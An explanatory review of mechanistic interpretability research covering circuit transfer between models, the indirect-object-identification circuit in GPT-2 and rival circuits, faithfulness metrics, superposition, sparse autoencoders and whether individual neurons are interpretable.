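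On the name task, Sun and Toneva's similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, and Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent. Relying on the score instead of explaining the larger model has two problems. A couple of pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear. More importantly, researchers must already know each model's circuit to use the method, and Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier studies. For a large model with no known circuit, researchers would first have to find one, which is much of the work the method is supposed to save.

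Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, try to predict the larger model's circuit from the smaller one's. They first score how important each head and MLP block in the small model is for a task. A learned table of weights W then converts these scores into scores for the large model:

score of large-model component j = Σ_i (score of small-model component i) · W(i,j)

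To train W, they run the large model on a prompt and on an altered version of it. They convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, and set the component's activation to m times its value on the original prompt plus (1 − m) times its value on the altered one. They adjust W to make the output match the output on the original prompt while keeping m high for as few components as possible.

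The tests covered six tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and measured faithfulness averaged over many circuit sizes. For each task, W was trained only on the other five. Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from Llama-3 1B scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.25 for circuits predicted with a random table and 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. Scrambling the small model's scores removed most of the benefit, which shows that those scores supply useful information.

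The direct method scored only 0.26 on addition, barely above random, so it was a weak baseline to beat. The other five tasks also included subtraction, which is closely related to addition. Transfer was worse when the models differed more in size, and considerably worse for the Qwen-2.5 models. Because W matches components by importance, it can at most indicate where to look in the large model, and it provides no evidence that the two models use the same algorithm.

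### Different families

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. They measured how consistently inputs with similar hidden states in one model also had similar hidden states in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. They split each model at a decision point, the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should transfer between families, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

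The numbers support this only weakly. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a score of 0.875 may largely reflect a shared transformer architecture and doesn't establish a shared algorithm. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Low similarity doesn't establish different algorithms either, because late hidden states prepare the first word of an answer, and two models that reason alike might differ there simply because one tends to begin with "The" and the other with "To".

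They also removed single attention heads in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Removing the most influential head changed between 43% and 63% of answers in the four models they classify as using standard multi-head attention, and 20% in the other two, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. But two of the four "multi-head" models belong to the Qwen-2.5 family, which also uses grouped-query attention, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention type. If attention type does cause the difference, circuits found in older models may be a poor guide to newer ones, many of which use grouped-query attention.

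Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separates the kinds of transfer more clearly by comparing programming concepts in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For a concept such as Python's "for" loop, Wilam collected the neurons active on every prompt containing such a loop, then removed those also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, as in a comment. The share of neurons left indicates how much the model distinguishes the concept from the word.

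The concepts ranked fairly similarly by share in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for 58 Python concepts and 0.67 for 57 Rust concepts. But the shares peaked in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. Part of this gap could come from the method, which counts a neuron as active above the same fixed threshold in both models even if their activations differ in scale. Still, a concept's location in one of these models doesn't reliably indicate its location in the other.

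Models from different families differ in training data, architecture and starting weights at once, so these comparisons cannot show which difference caused a mismatch. The evidence on data alone is limited. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a different dataset, and induction heads formed in the same way. Singh and colleagues shifted when the heads formed by changing the properties of their artificial data.

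### After further training

A circuit may also fail to transfer to a later version of the same model. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, after an unusually drastic change. Developers had converted them into masked diffusion models by further training. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides.

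Kong and colleagues identified the 1,000 most important connections for each of four tasks before and after the conversion. The table shows the approximate number of shared connections, calculated from their reported overlap ratios, and the average layer of the important components. Each cell lists the Qwen pair first and the LLaMA pair second.

| Task | Connections shared | Average layer before | Average layer after |
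|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 320; 160 | 17.5; 18.2 | 20.4; 19.8 |
| Giving a year later than a stated one | 450; 100 | 18.7; 17.3 | 14.4; 11.7 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 370; 35 | 13.7; 13.1 | 3.8; 3.9 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16; 60 | 16.5; 17.1 | 4.8; 5.3 |

In the first two tasks, the model can work out the answer from the text before it. Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models largely keep the inherited pathways for such tasks and reorganise the pathways for the others. The shift in depth supports this conclusion, because the important components moved about 10 to 12 layers earlier in the last two tasks, but much less or in the other direction in the first two. The connections support it less well. Even on the name task, most of the top 1,000 connections had changed, and the Qwen pair kept more of them when filling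 in phrases than when completing names.

Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both versions solved, about 20% of the total for the arithmetic task. The conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the model produces text, so they attribute the shift to the process as a whole.

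## Indirect object identification: a circuit in GPT-2 and its rivals

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The circuit that performs it has been studied more than any other circuit in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described it in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI trained on ordinary text. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the other.

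Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
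| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
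| Backup name movers | final "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) send the name movers both the name and the position to avoid, and the position matters more. The position signal is in effect a pointer to the fourth token. Wang and colleagues traced this pointer to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in activations that pointed to a different position reduced the logit gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from a sentence with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The position of the repeated name is therefore a good candidate for a discrete variable. Unusually, the induction heads here supply a position instead of predicting the next token.

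### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues found the heads with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. For each prompt, they wrote a second one with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then replaced one head's activation with its activation from the second prompt, but only along the head's direct path to a chosen target.

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the logits. Patching any of three heads sharply reduced the gap between the two names' logits, and they called these heads name movers. To check that the heads copy names, they applied each head's matrices to the hidden states of various names. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers, found four S-inhibition heads, and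 repeated the search from those.

Patching two other heads, called negative name movers, increased the gap. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident to limit the loss when it is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) cites later work with a similar explanation, that the heads limit the model's confidence in a copied name.

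To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation on the three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit gap. But they left all the MLP blocks intact, and the model could not do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. The 26 heads therefore describe how names move through the model but leave the MLP neurons' contribution unexplained.

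The account also implies that repeating Mary's name should cause errors, since it holds that the model relies on detecting repeats. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by adding a sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead had no such effect. But the three steps, applied literally, would leave no name at all when both names are repeated, and the model still favored the right one 77% of the time, so it must use some information that the algorithm leaves out.

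### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. In an intact model, four of the eight behave much like weak name movers, while the behavior of the others varies and includes copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

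Self-repair also occurs outside this circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. In GPT-2 small, ablation alone would have made the name movers look almost unimportant, although they contribute most to the correct answer in the intact model.

Faithfulness doesn't reveal such redundancy either. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are missing from both. If F is the average logit gap, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

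|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the difference was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's gap than the 26 heads did, yet was clearly less complete.

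### What the score depends on

The 87% figure also depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders scored the same circuit in several reasonable ways. The score rose when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads. It fell when they used activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, or ablated heads at every token instead of only where the circuit leaves them out. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about specific connections at specific tokens. The measurement that best matches it gave a median well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit leaves out something that works against the right answer.

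The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the average gaps gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides how much the circuit's accuracy varies. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single prompts vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

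Some of this sensitivity comes from ambiguity about what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to explain which name the model picks. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled Tracr network that computes the share of x's in a string, where the true program is known. One head uses the tokens' positions. Because these are the same for every input, the connection that carries them belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but they recovered its circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit assumed the same ablation.

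In Yavuz's example from a trained model, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit gap by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, so later layers probably depended on them but got no information from them about Paris or Stockholm.

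### One task, several mechanisms

Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". Their algorithm treats both orders the same way, but the model may not. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness was consistently higher when the subject came first.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For a head that attends to a certain token, their method splits up what earlier components added to the hidden states, and removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the components that added those pieces. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct groups depending on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes of wording.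 The heads received different kinds of information in different groups, so they identified the right name in different ways. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the information passing between them was often specific to one language.

They also had a language model describe each piece of information in words, and tested whether the description picked out the right contexts better than random ones. It did for 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Three models from three families can't establish a trend with size, but the falling rate isn't encouraging for larger models.

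Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Some variants of the name task had three people, an extra sentence, or the passive voice. Another called the people "Person X" and "Person Y" and ended in "Person", so the model only had to supply the letter. For each variant, the circuit was the 5% of connections that mattered most. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

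| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The induction-head circuit again transfers best, since sequence continuation is the usual test for induction heads. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred well between name orders in only one direction. The circuit for sentences with Mary first had a faithfulness of only 0.52 on sentences with John first, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. On sentences with Mary first, the John-first circuit's faithfulness was just 0.04 lower than the Mary-first circuit's.

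Three of the four two-way failures in the name task were between names and letters, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. One possible reason is that the letter prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared before both X and Y, so induction heads would promote both letters. The fourth failure, in Llama-3.1 8B, was between sentences with three people and sentences with an extra clause about Mary.

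Rai and colleagues treat the seven failures as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms within a task, though not all of the failures are large. In the Llama case, the circuit for three people still scored 0.91 on the other variant, compared with a best available score of 0.98. The seven pairs of circuits also overlap substantially, by 0.30 to 0.48, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of connections would overlap by 0.026, while circuits from two halves of the same variant overlap by 0.58. For circuits of equal size, the seven pairs share between 46% and 65% of their connections, and about 73% is the most one could expect. The variants seem to use many of the same connections in different ways, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that components recur while the information they carry changes. *A Practical Review of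 Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, from 2024, cites evidence that the name circuit also shares components, such as induction heads, with circuits for other tasks.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it mixes mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B on a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's problems, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Between them, the separate circuits contained 98% of the mixed circuit's connections, so the search had largely merged the two.

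Their remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the grouping mostly separated the variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from a random split.

### Rival circuits for the same sentences

A more basic challenge is that very different circuits can handle the same sentences. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that could choose the right name with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Removing either circuit from the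 model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, overlap was between 5% and 11%.

Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are already active in the intact model, so these are not backups. Their explanation is that the logit gap is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, and the number of possible subsets of those connections grows very quickly with the size of the model. Many subsets therefore have nearly the same sum, and a small difference between sums doesn't change which name the model predicts. They prove a version of this, assuming the model is approximately linear near the inputs in question. If they are right, larger models should have even more rival circuits.

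Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. That is still far more than chance would produce, and with those 11 connections alone, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three, with which the model was right 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

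That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the intact model, it attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the correct answer. In the three-connection circuit, it receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it should attend equally to every token. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower John's logit more, leaving "Mary" as the answer. If this reading is correct, the circuit picks the name with the fewest mentions, and the ablation created a method that the model doesn't normally use, much as Drori's searches found circuits that relied on the wrong name.

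The chain is not essential either. When Chen and colleagues ruled out all three connections, their search failed on the full set of prompts, but it succeeded when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

Some of this variety comes from a lenient test. The circuits only had to rank one name above another, with the rest of the model set to zero, a condition that never occurs in normal use. Chen and colleagues also tried a search method called edge pruning, which replaces removed connections with realistic activations. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A stricter test therefore rules out many of the alternative circuits, but more than one still passes.

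### The case for a stable algorithm

Defenders of circuit analysis can accept that components vary and argue that the algorithm is what matters. The best evidence for this comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance hardly changed.

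To see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they measured three links in the circuit: from the repeat detectors to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the final heads to the output. For each link, they ablated its heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have played the same part. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable to the end of training. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last link. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

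Unlike GPT-2's circuit, the one in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, though larger Pythia models did have them. The kind of head that Wang and colleagues had found working against the right answer in GPT-2 helped in Pythia, because there it mainly lowered the logit of the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads acting directly on its output attended to neither name.

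This is good evidence that "find the repeated name, avoid it, copy the other one" describes a real algorithm, and that the algorithm persists when the heads that implement it change. But the researchers designed the three measurements to detect an algorithm they already had in mind. A share of 50% leaves room for a second mechanism, and an average over prompts would not show that the model handles the two name orders differently. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may not show the same stability. The algorithm seems accurate as a coarse description, but the details needed to predict the model's answer to an unusual sentence vary with the wording.

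### The same approach at 70 billion parameters

In 2023, it was an open question whether researchers could use these methods on a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried them on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how, on multiple-choice questions, the model gets from knowing the right answer to naming its letter. They needed a large model because the version with seven billion parameters chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, while the 70-billion version did so 68% of the time.

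Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each component added directly to the logit of the correct answer's letter. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Patching in the activations of all 45 from another question was enough to recover nearly all of the model's performance on that question. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct answer's letter and copy it.

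They then studied what determines where these heads attend. On ordinary questions, they could compress the information that directs attention to three dimensions without loss of performance, and it seemed to represent roughly "the nth item in a list". This resembles the pointer in GPT-2, since the model again passes on a position. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, however, this explained only part of the heads' behaviour. They also traced only the final stage of the circuit in detail, and did not investigate how the model determines the right answer. Their methods for finding components therefore scaled well, but they still had difficulty working out what those components compute.

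Later searches for complete circuits of heads and blocks have often used smaller models, partly because larger ones require more computation. Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest Pythia models for this reason. Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model Rai and colleagues used, has about a million connections to consider, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

For larger models, some researchers have turned to groups of neurons. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Researchers gave the model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is the villain, Scar. When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

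Yavuz tested how much of such a group is necessary, using three models with between one and two billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character and then to that character's enemy. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the first step alone. This made the models prefer the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

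## Neurons or learned features: what the parts of a large model are

Yavuz and Goodfire intervened on neurons, but researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right parts to study. They have to settle this before they can look for an algorithm, because an algorithm consists of variables and steps, and nobody can test a step without knowing where the model holds the variables it uses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when a sum has a carry and 0 when it doesn't, plus 1 if the text is in French. A researcher who wants to remove the carry from an English prompt copies in the activation from a French prompt without a carry, which is 1. Later layers then receive the signals for both "no carry" and "French". The output may look chaotic even if the model handles both variables in an orderly way.

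Neurons are a natural place to start because the architecture treats each one individually. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change a model's predictions if the weights are adjusted to match, but rotating the neurons' values does make a difference. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Training could therefore give each neuron its own concept, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

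### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, described by Olah and colleagues, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations.

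The leading explanation has been superposition, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 is

cos θ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

If the directions are random, each product has a typical size of about 1/d and is as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel when added, leaving about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. For d = 4,096, a common size in models with around eight billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the angle between the directions is about 89 degrees.

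At least e^(dε²/4) such directions fit into d dimensions without any two having a cosine larger than ε in absolute value. With d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 for ε = 0.2. *What are polysemantic neurons* derives this kind of exponential growth from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions. It cautions that the estimate concerns how many concepts a model could store, and that it is unclear whether a model could do useful computation with that many.

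Concepts that share a space also interfere. If a hidden state with d dimensions is the sum of m active concepts, each with strength 1, then reading one of them gives 1 plus an error from the others, typically about √(m/d). With 40 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.1, which a threshold can remove. With 1,000 it is about 0.5, and the readings become unreliable. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at any time.

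Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were rare enough, their directions, here labelled A to E in order, formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only A is present, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the others, which correctly identifies A. But if A and C are both present, their sum points along B. The readings are then 0.19 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.19 for C, so the same steps leave only B, which is absent. Such mistakes add little to the network's overall error if A and C rarely occur together.

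If language models work like this, a neuron would respond to whichever concepts happened not to interfere with each other. Studying that combination would reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a model stores two concepts along the diagonals between two neurons, so both neurons respond to both concepts even though each concept could have its own neuron. A model might also store concepts non-linearly, or compose its representations without having separate features.

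### Learning the features with a second model

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on activations that they have collected from the model. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D · f + b_D

and its training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f_i

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and x̂ is a copy of x rebuilt from them. The first term of the loss penalises differences between x and x̂, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of W_D is a learned feature, a direction that the autoencoder adds to the copy whenever that feature is active. In the pentagon example, an autoencoder with five features could learn the five directions and describe A with a single active feature, even though x has only two numbers.

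A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. Each feature has a direction it reads from the hidden state and a direction it writes back. The dot product of one feature's write direction and a later feature's read direction gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Researchers use these connections to build circuits out of features instead of heads or neurons.

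Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, then scored the neurons and the learned features for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. This result persuaded many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons.

Learned features have several known faults, however. They vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that two autoencoders for the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared just 30% of those features when they differed only in their seed. If the model had one true list of features and the method found it, the two lists should have matched. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the method also finds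 plausible features in networks with random weights, where there is nothing to find.

Autoencoders also fail to copy everything in a layer's hidden states. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a single layer's hidden states with an autoencoder's copies. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Researchers had mostly reported the rise in loss itself, which looks small. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was from OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million features and kept about a tenth of the model's effective compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers takes several autoencoders, so the errors can add up.

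Learned features also did badly on practical tasks. In AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output towards them, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to satirical lyrics about the field, cites this result, though a later reply disputes it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. In their tests, an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests better.

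Learned features remained useful despite these faults, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. But the faults gave researchers a reason to look at neurons again, since a list of all the neurons doesn't depend on any random seed beyond the model's own and leaves nothing out.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons need not be larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb.

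Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in October 2026. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the cat-and-car neuron and on the first circuit that researchers attributed to superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that both were misreadings. In the circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons in a form that later layers could recover, but Cammarata's re-examination found no later neuron that read that combination. Cammarata's new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

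The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining the same image classifier, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without adding neurons or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This should not have helped if the neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. Superposition predicts that they would instead mix more unrelated things.

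For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Newer models have neurons with a gate, whose activation is a product of two terms:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the hidden state, g and u are vectors fixed in training, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The second term can be negative while the gate is open, so a neuron can have strong activations of either sign. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and judges them separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. Gao and colleagues had needed a special and very expensive training method to get readable neurons, whereas on this account ordinary training already produces most of them.

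The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually takes on neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The example is convincing because Cammarata could watch these changes happen. Without such a history, a generous reader could probably connect almost any two topics through a chain of associations, and the score would then partly reflect the reader's ingenuity. Cammarata acknowledges that the score also depends on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the score as a rough guide, not a precise measurement.

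In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied some more objective tests, using the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and grouped the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and used these descriptions in three ways:

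- A judge model decided whether a neuron would respond to a passage or whether the passage was random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- An agent wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

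The first test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would be enough to separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The second test is more demanding, because the rest of the model has to be able to use the simulated values. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that these affect later layers the most.

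It is also unclear how well the descriptions hold on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Explanations matter most in cases like these, where a person can't tell from the prompt what the model will do.

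### Judging a neuron by its output

A neuron that responds to a strange mixture of texts can still have a single function. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1 8B that helps the model produce the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, and an automatic description of those texts did not mention John.

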